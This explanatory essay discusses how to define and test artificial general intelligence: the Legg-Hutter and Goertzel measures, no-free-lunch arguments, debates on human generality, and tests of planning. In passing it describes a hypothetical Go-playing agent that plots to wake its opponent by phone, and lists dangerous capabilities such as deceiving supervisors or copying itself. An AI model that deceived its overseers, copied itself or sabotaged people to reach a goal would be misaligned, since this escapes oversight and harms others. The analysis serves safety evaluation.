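# Defining general intelligence as the ability to evaluate, plan and acquire competencies toward any goal

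## What the definition says and where it comes from

Much of the writing on AI safety defines general intelligence as the ability to repeatedly evaluate a situation, make a plan, and acquire any missing competencies and resources, in pursuit of any goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays, because it can't pursue goals outside chess.

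An ordinary example can illustrate every part of the definition. Suppose a retired bus driver from Leeds agrees to open a bakery in Porto, though she has never baked for money and speaks no Portuguese. She starts by evaluating which streets lack a bakery, what permits a food business needs, how far her savings will go and what she cannot yet do. Then she plans the order of her steps, which matters because the bank wants to see a lease and the landlord wants to see money. She closes some gaps by acquiring competencies, which are abilities to do particular kinds of task well. She learns to handle dough and to speak enough Portuguese to deal with suppliers. She closes other gaps by acquiring resources, such as a loan or an oven. Resources and competencies can substitute for each other, so if her bread stays bad, she can hire a baker. She has to repeat the process when the first loan application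 fails, or when the shop opens and the neighbours want cake instead of bread.

"Any goal" means that the ability isn't limited to one kind of task. A woman who opens a bakery has general intelligence in this sense if she could also evaluate, plan and learn what she needed to organise a chess tournament, or to pursue a harmful goal such as ruining a rival bakery. An ability that only let her open bakeries would be a specialised skill.

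Researchers have standard terms for the parts of this story. The woman is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Porto, including its banks, flour and customers, is her environment, which is everything she acts on and observes. Her world model is her internal representation of how the environment responds to actions, and she uses it to predict what a hotter oven will do to a crust. Opening the bakery is her final goal if she pursues it for its own sake. Getting the loan is an instrumental goal, one she pursues because it helps her reach another. Goal flexibility is being able to apply the same reasoning ability to many different goals.

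### Who states which part

This definition combines wording from several sources, and its oldest part is the pairing of goals with environments. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They condensed these into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula. Their definition does not mention learning, which they treat as implicit because the capacity to learn helps an agent succeed in many environments.

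Most of the other parts appear somewhere in their collection. J. P. Das includes planning, H. Woodrow "the capacity to acquire capacity", and D. Poole an agent that is "flexible to changing environments and changing goals". Ray Kurzweil also writes of making optimal use of limited resources, and Pei Wang of adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. Both treat scarcity as a condition the agent works under, and neither describes an agent that acquires more resources.

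*Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, emphasises learning. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated the entry in 2017. It starts by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. An AGI would share this human ability and could learn many domains, "including domains it had no inkling of when it was switched on".

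A longer Arbital entry, *General intelligence*, adds planning within and across the domains an agent has learned. It gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, which pursues a win only through legal moves. A general agent with the same aim might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse after a bad night's sleep, that a ringing telephone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then plan to have the opponent woken by phone the night before a game, using knowledge of domains that nobody programmed into it.

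The part about resources comes most clearly from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Byrnes (2024) gives an example close to the bakery: an AI receives seed capital and founds a company as skilfully as the most competent human chief executive working remotely. He was describing a future system and wrote that ChatGPT was definitely not one. His talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI* likewise describes AGI as less like today's AI and more like a new intelligent species on the planet. In *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to the neuroscientist, he writes that the prototypical AGI uses tools, resources and other AIs as needed, and finds or builds more when those fall short. If asked to fold proteins without knowing how, it would download AlphaFold, an existing program for the job, or read the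 textbooks and start inventing it if it did not exist.

The nearest source for "any goal" is Ruthenis's *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ruthenis writes that the generality of general intelligence extends to "being retargetable towards arbitrary objectives", and compares it to a function in a computer program that must be given an objective as input every time it is called. So a general intelligence needs no fixed goal, but each step of its reasoning is a step toward some outcome.

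Ruthenis gives five descriptions of the ability, meant as different angles on one thing:

- navigating any environment;
- generating good rules of thumb for a new environment without much trial and error;
- pulling from the world model whatever bears on the current task, including very surprising news;
- changing course when the environment changes while staying aimed at the goal;
- keeping on track across several environments and levels of abstraction.

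The last two give the word "repeatedly" its meaning. When the bus driver's loan falls through, she changes her plan but keeps the bakery as her goal.

Herd (2024), in *Real AGI*, starts from the study of how brains perform complex cognition and reaches a definition that Herd calls highly similar to Byrnes's. Herd's phrase is "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Reasoning here means taking more time to think in order to be more accurate, and reflection means thinking about one's own thinking. Autonomy means acting without close direction, which includes setting new subgoals. Learning has to be continuous, from ongoing experience. Herd says that all of these arguably follow from full generality. A mind that can think about anything can think about itself, and one that can think about topics missing from its training has to learn as it goes. The argument for autonomy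 is weaker. Herd claims only that generality "almost requires" it, as a way to gather useful information, and is right to hedge, since people could give a passive system the information it lacks.

These writers disagree about whether the ability comes in degrees. Ruthenis holds that a system either has it or does not. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it comes in degrees. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play only chess. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo broke records in chess too, and the same algorithm did well at Atari games, but it still could not fetch milk from a shop. Byrnes also claims no sharp line. The disagreement matters less for testing than it first appears to. Ruthenis's binary property is an internal mechanism, and Ruthenis concedes that a weak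 AGI would behave much like a system without it, so a tester who sees only behaviour has to work with degrees either way.

### The history of the term

The goal of building a generally intelligent machine is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". According to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), AI research began with the "thinking machine" as its ultimate goal, and the early projects aiming at it all failed. The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and can replace people in work from running a mine to planning a battle.

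The term spread from a different source, a book on powerful AI that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that they could not settle on a title, and that "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who later collected definitions with Hutter, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it, though he did not love it. He disliked "strong AI", the term Kurzweil then used, because it implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting. It also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for a thesis about machines having minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

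The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" remained unsettled after the name was adopted. In _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, Bennett (2025) calls the term "something of a Rorschach test", compares several definitions, and favors defining intelligence as adaptation.

### Skills, human likeness and consciousness

Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging general intelligence by how much a system learns, rather than how much it knows. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but she struggles on any other, whereas Beth can also find a way around rush-hour traffic. People often mistake a long list of existing skills for general intelligence, but a system may have acquired those skills the way Alice learned her routes.

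General intelligence also need not be humanlike. Humans have evolved specialities such as throwing stones and outwitting one another, and according to Arbital's longer entry, a mind without them could be weaker than a human overall and still be general. For a related reason, the preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "AGI" rather than "human-level intelligence". Human competence varies so much from task to task that a human level is hard to define for a machine designed differently. IQ is no substitute, because it measures differences among humans, while the thing to explain is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In the entry's comparison, someone building the first aeroplane should study how birds stay up at all rather than why one pigeon outflies another.

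Gubrud had already excluded consciousness in 1997, writing that his systems "do not have to be 'conscious'" or have any other competence that their application does not require. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, states that whether a system is conscious has no bearing on its ability to take dangerous actions.

### Why an ability to gain abilities

Defining intelligence as a list of skills does not explain why people can drive cars and do algebra, which evolution did not prepare them for. Yudkowsky infers that tasks which look unrelated must share much of their underlying cognitive work, because otherwise humans would not outperform other primates at so many of them.

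In the interview Byrnes was answering, Richards doubted that any one system could ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a grandmother's visit. Byrnes suggests putting "building a system for" in front of each item. Folding proteins and managing traffic share almost no expertise, but working out what kind of system could do each job, and then building it, takes many of the same skills. He imagines giving the mathematician John von Neumann thirty years, a computing cluster and the relevant literature for each task, and each time concludes that "maybe" he would succeed. The argument rests on plausibility, not experiment, but it shows why a definition should target the skill of working things out.

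A list of skills also poses a problem for safety writers, because it describes a system only on the day of the test. A test of the general Go player before the match would have found no telephone skills, but their absence would not have protected anyone for long because the player could acquire them.

CeSIA takes the other side, arguing that what matters for safety is what a system can do. A system able to deceive people is dangerous whether it learned deception or memorised it. This view is sound for a system whose skills don't change, but less helpful for one that gains skills after its evaluation. The ability to gain skills is itself a capability, so it belongs among those that CeSIA wants people to measure. It is hard to measure because, as Byrnes notes, whatever task a tester picks, the AI may already know how to do it. This difficulty explains the interest in skill-acquisition efficiency,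 which is how much new competence a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The AI researcher François Chollet made this efficiency his definition of intelligence.

The definition describes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal, with no requirement to question the goal. Two claims about such intelligence are common in the safety literature. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learns chess under one reward function and would learn suicide chess under another. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. Neither claim is part of the definition, which covers a system's ability to get resources but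 not how often it will seek them.

### The order of work

"Any goal" cannot be literal, so anyone applying the definition to a real system has to say which goals and environments count. Arbital's longer entry gives a counterexample in which the goal is to name a long random string after seeing its hash, a scrambled fingerprint that no one can reverse if the method is secure. A trivial program with the string stored inside can do this, but no general intelligence that fits in the universe can work it out from the hash. Byrnes reads the G in AGI as "general as in not specific", the sense used in general remarks about the weather, not as "universal".

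The next step is to test each part of the definition: evaluating and planning, acquiring competencies, acquiring resources, and continuing to do all of these. For current AI models, the result depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that stores its notes, runs its tools and gives it observations. Performance on long tasks is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs.

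To reach a verdict, the tester must then decide how much of each part is enough. The safety problems come last because they depend on which parts the system has. A system that plans well but can't acquire resources poses different risks from one that can also raise the money to carry out its plans.

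## Choosing which goals and environments count

Nobody can test a system on every possible goal, or average its results over all of them equally, because there are infinitely many. Equal weights would add up to infinity, or to zero if each weight were zero. A tester therefore has to give some goals more weight than others, for example by leaving some out, which gives them a weight of zero.

The weights matter because one system rarely beats another at everything. Suppose the bus driver with the bakery has a cousin who would fail as a baker but could organise an excellent chess tournament. Which of them is better at pursuing "any goal" depends on how much weight baking gets relative to organising chess tournaments, which the definition doesn't specify.

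### Weighting environments by their simplicity

The best-known proposal tries to derive the weights mathematically. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) model an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent if it guesses the number of heads. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess. The reward represents the goal, so "any goal" here means any computable rule for giving rewards.

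The measure is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that turns the history so far into the next action.
- μ is one environment, with its goal built in.
- E is the set of environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. They may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
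- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

K is easiest to understand for strings of digits. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. Almost all long random strings have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

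Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, yet 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Similarly, many explanations fit what an agent has seen so far in an unfamiliar environment. Under these weights, agents that favour the simple explanation do better on average. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

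The formula has no term for evaluating, planning or learning, so these abilities raise the score only by increasing the agent's rewards. In another of the paper's examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can either rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs.

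Specialized systems score low on this scale. Deep Blue would collect nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess is one environment with a fairly long program, so it adds little to the sum. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learner, which mostly repeats whatever action has brought the most reward so far, would outscore Deep Blue. They were less sure how people would compare, because much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses, and they wondered whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. That doubt matters to a tester who wants to know whether a system can run a company, because most of the weight falls on environments with very short programs, which look nothing like a company.

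The exact measure also can't serve as a test, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by generating random environments, testing the agent in each, and replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

### How the weights can change the ranking

A toy case with only three environments shows how much depends on K.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
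|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Agent A, a specialist that does well only in the first environment, scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003125 = 0.253125. Agent B, a generalist that does reasonably well everywhere, scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028125 = 0.253125. The two tie, although a plain average would put B far ahead, at 0.73 against 0.4.

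Swapping the first two complexities, so that the first environment has K = 3 and the second has K = 2, lowers A's score to 0.165625 and raises B's to 0.290625, although neither agent has changed.

A swap like this can happen because K depends on the reference machine, the idealised general-purpose computer that runs the programs. Similarly, a job that takes one line in a programming language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. Any general-purpose machine can simulate any other with a fixed translating program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program. This difference hardly matters for a very long string, but K is an exponent in the intelligence measure, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

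Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change how agents ranked, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gave a much bleaker analysis. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI weights every possible environment by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the top score by design, provided its weights and the measure's come from the same machine.

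They then show that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI score near zero. They take AIXI's first action and define an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine's scale, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, they bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, as close as they like to the top score. They call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective".

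Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. A rule could require that the machine and some standard machine be able to simulate each other using short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a stable average over all machines, based on how short these simulation programs are, and found that none exists.

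This undermines the hope that mathematics would choose the weights without human judgment. The formula is still useful for making an existing judgment explicit, because anyone who uses it must state every weight.

### Weighting goals separately

Goertzel's alternative accepts that the weights are a choice. He presented it in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, which aims at the kind of intelligence that humans and practical AI systems have, combining "an element of universality with a certain degree of specialization". Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the measure, which he calls pragmatic general intelligence:

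Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), added up over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

Here ν is the weight of an environment, and γ is the weight of a goal within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 if it isn't. For example, τ would be 0 for judging a new bakery's profit after one afternoon. V is again the expected reward, but for one goal over one interval.

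Separating goals from environments suits the definition better than combining them. For Legg and Hutter, opening a bakery in Porto and ruining a rival's bakery in Porto are two different environments. In Goertzel's version, they are two goals in one environment, so a tester can test goal flexibility directly by changing the goal in the same environment and seeing whether the agent copes.

A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the expected reward for each goal by the computing resources the agent used on it. The loans and ovens that an agent acquires don't count as computing resources. This division can reverse a ranking. Suppose the bakery has a weight of 0.75 in one town and the chess tournament has a weight of 0.25. One agent scores 0.8 on the bakery and 0.4 on the tournament, using 10 and 2 units of computing. A second agent scores 0.4 and 0.2, using 4 units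 and 1 unit. The first agent leads by 0.7 to 0.35 before the division, but the second leads by 0.125 to 0.11 after it.

Legg and Hutter had already argued against including such costs in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. For safety purposes, their side is stronger, because an agent that can carry out a harmful plan only at great expense can still carry it out. A tester can report the agent's running cost separately, since it affects how many people can afford to use the agent.

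Goertzel also defines intellectual breadth as the entropy of an agent's successes, which measures how evenly they spread across situations. It breaks the tie in the toy case. With the original weights and equal use of computing resources, the specialist A has a breadth of 0.56 bits and the generalist B has 1.38. But an agent that scored 0.01 in every environment would be exactly as broad as one that scored 1 in all of them, so breadth is only informative alongside an ordinary score.

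This flexibility means that someone has to choose the weights ν and γ. Goertzel's formula is as easy to manipulate as Legg and Hutter's, but the manipulation is easier to spot when the weights are assigned to named goals than when they follow from the design of a hypothetical computer.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics think the no-free-lunch theorems show that no choice of weights can make general intelligence a workable idea. Broadly, these theorems prove that all learning methods perform equally well when every possible problem counts equally.

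For example, suppose a program has seen the correct yes-or-no labels for some photographs in a collection and must guess the label of one more. Of all the possible ways to label the whole collection that agree with the labels it has seen, exactly half have "yes" for the next photograph. The program's guess is therefore right in half of the cases, whatever it guesses and whatever method it uses.

David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, gives an example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Scientists often choose between methods by checking which one best predicts data they have held back. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who chose the method that predicts those data worst would do just as well.

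The no-free-lunch theorems show that a method does well to the extent that it fits the problems it meets. Wolpert writes that they don't recommend treating all problems as equally likely, which is a very special case. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all optimization methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which answer belongs to which input always produces another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. If someone shuffled the map of Porto so that each street's customers appeared at a random address, the result wouldn't resemble a town.

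So the theorems don't apply to the Legg-Hutter measure, because its weights are not uniform. Legg and Hutter make this point in reply to one such critic. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some methods beat others on average when simple problems get more weight.

Wolpert objects that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which method to use, since a method that does better under some weightings must do worse under others. Someone still has to show, with evidence, that the real world favours simplicity.

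*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that problems from unrelated fields have enough structure in common for one kind of learner to handle many of them. The researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images, then trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned even though the tables had no spatial structure for them to exploit. Their solutions were so compressible that the researchers could prove limits on their error that accounted for most of their performance. The researchers also found that the language model GPT-3 assigns higher probability to number sequences that short formulas generate, and that even language models with random, untrained settings share this bias toward simplicity.

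The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a system that outperforms every other when all conceivable problems count equally, but they allow one that can learn to bake, trade and program, because those problems come from the same orderly world.

### The objection that humans are not general

Much of the writing on AGI treats humans as proof that general intelligence exists. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) disagree in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive what they are missing.

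Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but modern programs beat him easily. They argue that humans as a species are bad at chess, and that Carlsen only looks good next to other humans. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do well and people do not.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the paper's four authors, had already made the case on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human generality is an illusion and that people lack the memory to search through chess moves as a computer does. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

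Hassabis conceded that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and AI foundation models come close to this because they are approximate Turing machines (idealised computers that can run any program). As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

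Goldfeder and colleagues answer that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but even if brains are, people have finite memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Their argument is stronger on this point. A home computer from 1985 is also an approximate Turing machine and could run any program given enough time and memory, yet nobody thinks it had general intelligence. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is the stronger half of his reply because it concerns what people have done with limited brains.

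The definition also suggests a better answer to the chess example. Goldfeder and colleagues note that writing a program to beat Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult, and it is humans who write such programs. Someone who wants to win chess games by any available means can build or download an engine, just as a person who needs to find fish in dark water can buy a sonar set. The comparison with Carlsen measures what a brain can do without tools. Under the definition, what matters is whether an agent can acquire the competence or resources it lacks, and by that standard people are very good at chess.

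A similar answer works against their argument from limited energy. They reason that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. That holds for a system that must master every task in advance, but an agent that learns tasks as they arise uses no energy on those that never do. A specialist may still win at its own task, but generality doesn't require an agent to be the best at anything. An agent could therefore be general even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right, as they probably are, that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry will lose to a dedicated protein folder.

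They also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that definitions covering everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's, are infeasible. The theorem can't support this, because it requires every environment to be weighted equally, and Legg and Hutter don't weight them that way. Their scale can still be useful even though no machine that could be built would reach the top of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say their idea is closest to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want to benchmark progress against humans.

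Like the definition, SAI is about gaining abilities, and the proposal correctly treats speed of learning as something testers can measure. One weakness of SAI as a replacement, however, is its very high bar. It would exclude a system that could learn any job as well as a competent professional but no better, even though such a system could already raise most of the safety problems people worry about.

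The other weakness is that SAI covers tasks outside the human domain only if they have "utility", which the paper doesn't define. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, but consider the exact meaning largely separate from their argument. However, a tester who measures speed of learning has to decide which tasks to time. This raises the problem of weights again, because a system that picks up new programming languages in minutes but never learns to negotiate will look very fast or very slow depending on what counts as useful.

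### Four practical choices

In practice, a tester will probably choose one of four scopes. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI in a similar way, from those that cover literally anything to those that cover the important things humans can do, but their ordering doesn't consider danger.

Counting **all computable tasks** is the scope least centred on humans. A test with this scope could detect an intelligence that was poor at conversation but superb at something no person has thought of. It suits theory, where the agents are mathematical objects and the tester can prove that one outscores another. It is nearly unusable for real systems because Kolmogorov complexity (K) is uncomputable, the choice of reference machine is arbitrary, and most of the weight falls on tiny artificial worlds.

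**Human tasks.** People can already do these tasks, so a system can't fail merely because the test was unfair. Human performance also gives a comparison, and there are plenty of tasks to choose from, including ones the system's developers never considered. The disadvantage, which LeCun and his co-authors describe, is that a system could be far better than people at something nobody thought to include.

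Tasks can be weighted by their economic value, as measured by wages and prices. This helps protect against bias because the tester didn't invent the weights. Definitions of AGI by economic value use this weighting. But it gives no weight to unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and little to many harmful goals, though a definition of general intelligence that covers any goal includes both.

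**Dangerous tasks.** A safety team may care mainly about whether a system can break into a bank's computers, deceive its supervisors or copy itself to another machine. Testing for these abilities gives an early warning, even about a system that is weak elsewhere. But high scores would not establish general intelligence, because a narrow hacking tool could get some of them, and low scores would not rule it out, because the tests cover only dangers that somebody has foreseen.

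Human tasks are the best default for judging whether a system meets the definition, as long as the system may use tools and some of the tasks are new to it. Dangerous tasks need a separate list and score, because in a combined score many harmless successes could obscure one alarming result, or readers could mistake that one result for generality.

Whichever scope the tester picks, someone may suspect it was chosen to get a particular answer. A weighting is suspect when it can't be explained without mentioning the system under test. The rigged measure in Leike and Hutter's proof is an example, because nobody could have written it down without first knowing AIXI's opening move. "Tasks that office workers do in a normal month" is a scope someone could have chosen before the system existed, while "tasks that can be finished in a text window without remembering last week" sounds more like a list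 of one product's strengths. A sceptic can also rig the scope against a system by adding whatever the latest one still can't do.

Another check is to calculate how unequal the weights must be for the result to hold. In the toy case, agent A beats agent B only if the first environment carries more than 60% of the total weight. Anyone who claims that A is more general must therefore justify giving that environment more weight than all the others combined. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the tester publishes the separate scores along with the total. The tester should also fix the tasks and weights before seeing any results, and keep the original set on record if either changes later.

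## Checking whether a system evaluates and plans

A tester who has chosen the goals and environments can start with the first two parts of the definition, evaluating and planning. It makes sense to test them together, because an agent needs an idea of its situation before it can plan, and the results of its plan show whether that idea was right. Suppose the bus driver in Porto has to choose an oven:

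1. She represents the situation. The shop has one small room and old wiring, and she has 9,000 euros left.
2. She predicts what each action would lead to. An electric oven might trip the fuses, and a gas oven would need a permit that takes until June.
3. She scores these predictions against her goal. Because she wants to open in May, the gas oven scores badly.
4. She acts, by buying the electric oven.
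5. She compares the outcome with her prediction. The fuses hold, but the loaves come out pale.
6. She revises her world model (this oven runs cooler than its dial shows) and her plan (bake for longer), and goes round again.

She relies mainly on her world model in the first two steps and on her goal in the third. This separation makes goal flexibility possible, because a new goal changes the scores but not what she knows about wiring and permits.

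A system can be good at some of these steps and bad at others. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a natural system to test because the company's president, Greg Brockman, has linked it to AGI. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Researchers have since connected Astra to robots, where planning mistakes are easy to see. In one task from *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra had to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl. Astra had chosen sensible subgoals but failed at the second step, predicting what its own action would do.

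### Fresh plans and stored responses

A system can also succeed without going through the cycle, by retrieving a response that worked before. For example, two apprentice bakers might both turn the oven down when a crust darkens, one because he has memorised the rule and the other because he predicts what more heat would do to the bread. Someone watching them on an ordinary morning couldn't tell which was which.

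A system that looks up stored responses can resemble one that plans, because a table can reproduce a planner's behaviour in a limited set of situations. Planners also reuse stored results, as people do when they boil an egg. The difference shows when a change makes the stored response wrong. If a customer orders a very dark rye loaf, an apprentice who has memorised a rule for turning the oven down will follow it and spoil the order, while one who is planning will leave the oven alone.

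Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that habits are relatively insensitive to the value of the goal. One standard test is to make a reward worthless, for example by feeding a rat until it is full, and then see whether the rat still presses the lever for food.

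### What success at long goals proves

A system that succeeds at many long goals must know a lot about its environment, whether or not it plans. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a precise version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of s, a and s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

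Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and don't change over time.
- The agent observes the whole state.

The agent always chooses the same action given the same goal and history. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal must come true now, at the next step or eventually. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. A failure rate of δ means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.2 could therefore still fail 90% of the time at a goal that a perfect agent fails 87.5% of the time.

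If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The limit shrinks as the agent manages longer goals or fails less often. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

In the proof, the estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a loaf rises in an old oven with probability 0.7, and a tester wants to infer this number from a baking robot's choices. The tester gives the robot a goal for the next ten loaves, which it can meet in two ways: it opens the front door first and at most k loaves rise, or it opens the back door first and more than k rise. The robot has to bake every loaf the same way, so it can only pick the more likely option. The tester repeats the offer with different values of k and records which door the robot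 opens first.

| k | Chance that at most k rise | Chance that more than k rise | Perfect robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Back door |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Back door |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Front door |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Front door |

The robot switches doors at k = 7, so the tester estimates P as 7/10. This estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, since a robot whose oven worked 68% of the time would switch at the same point. Each loaf involves two subgoals, baking it and getting the stated result, and opening the door adds one more, so the depth is 21. With δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error of at most √(0.42/20), or about 0.145.

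A robot with δ = 0.5 may open the wrong door whenever the worse option is at least half as likely as the better one. In the table, that is true at k = 6 and k = 7, so the robot could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The estimate would then be between 0.6 and 0.8, within the theorem's limit of about 0.205.

Longer goals give much tighter limits. With a thousand loaves, even a robot that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate would have to encode the oven's reliability to within about 0.046.

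The theorem is of little use for agents that handle only short goals. With a single loaf, the depth is 3 and the limit is 0.458, which is nearly useless. At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if every goal must come true immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's choices place no limit on the probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best. It would choose the better of two ovens whether they worked 70% and 60% of the time or 2% and 1%. Its success therefore isn't evidence that it has a world model, though it might have one.

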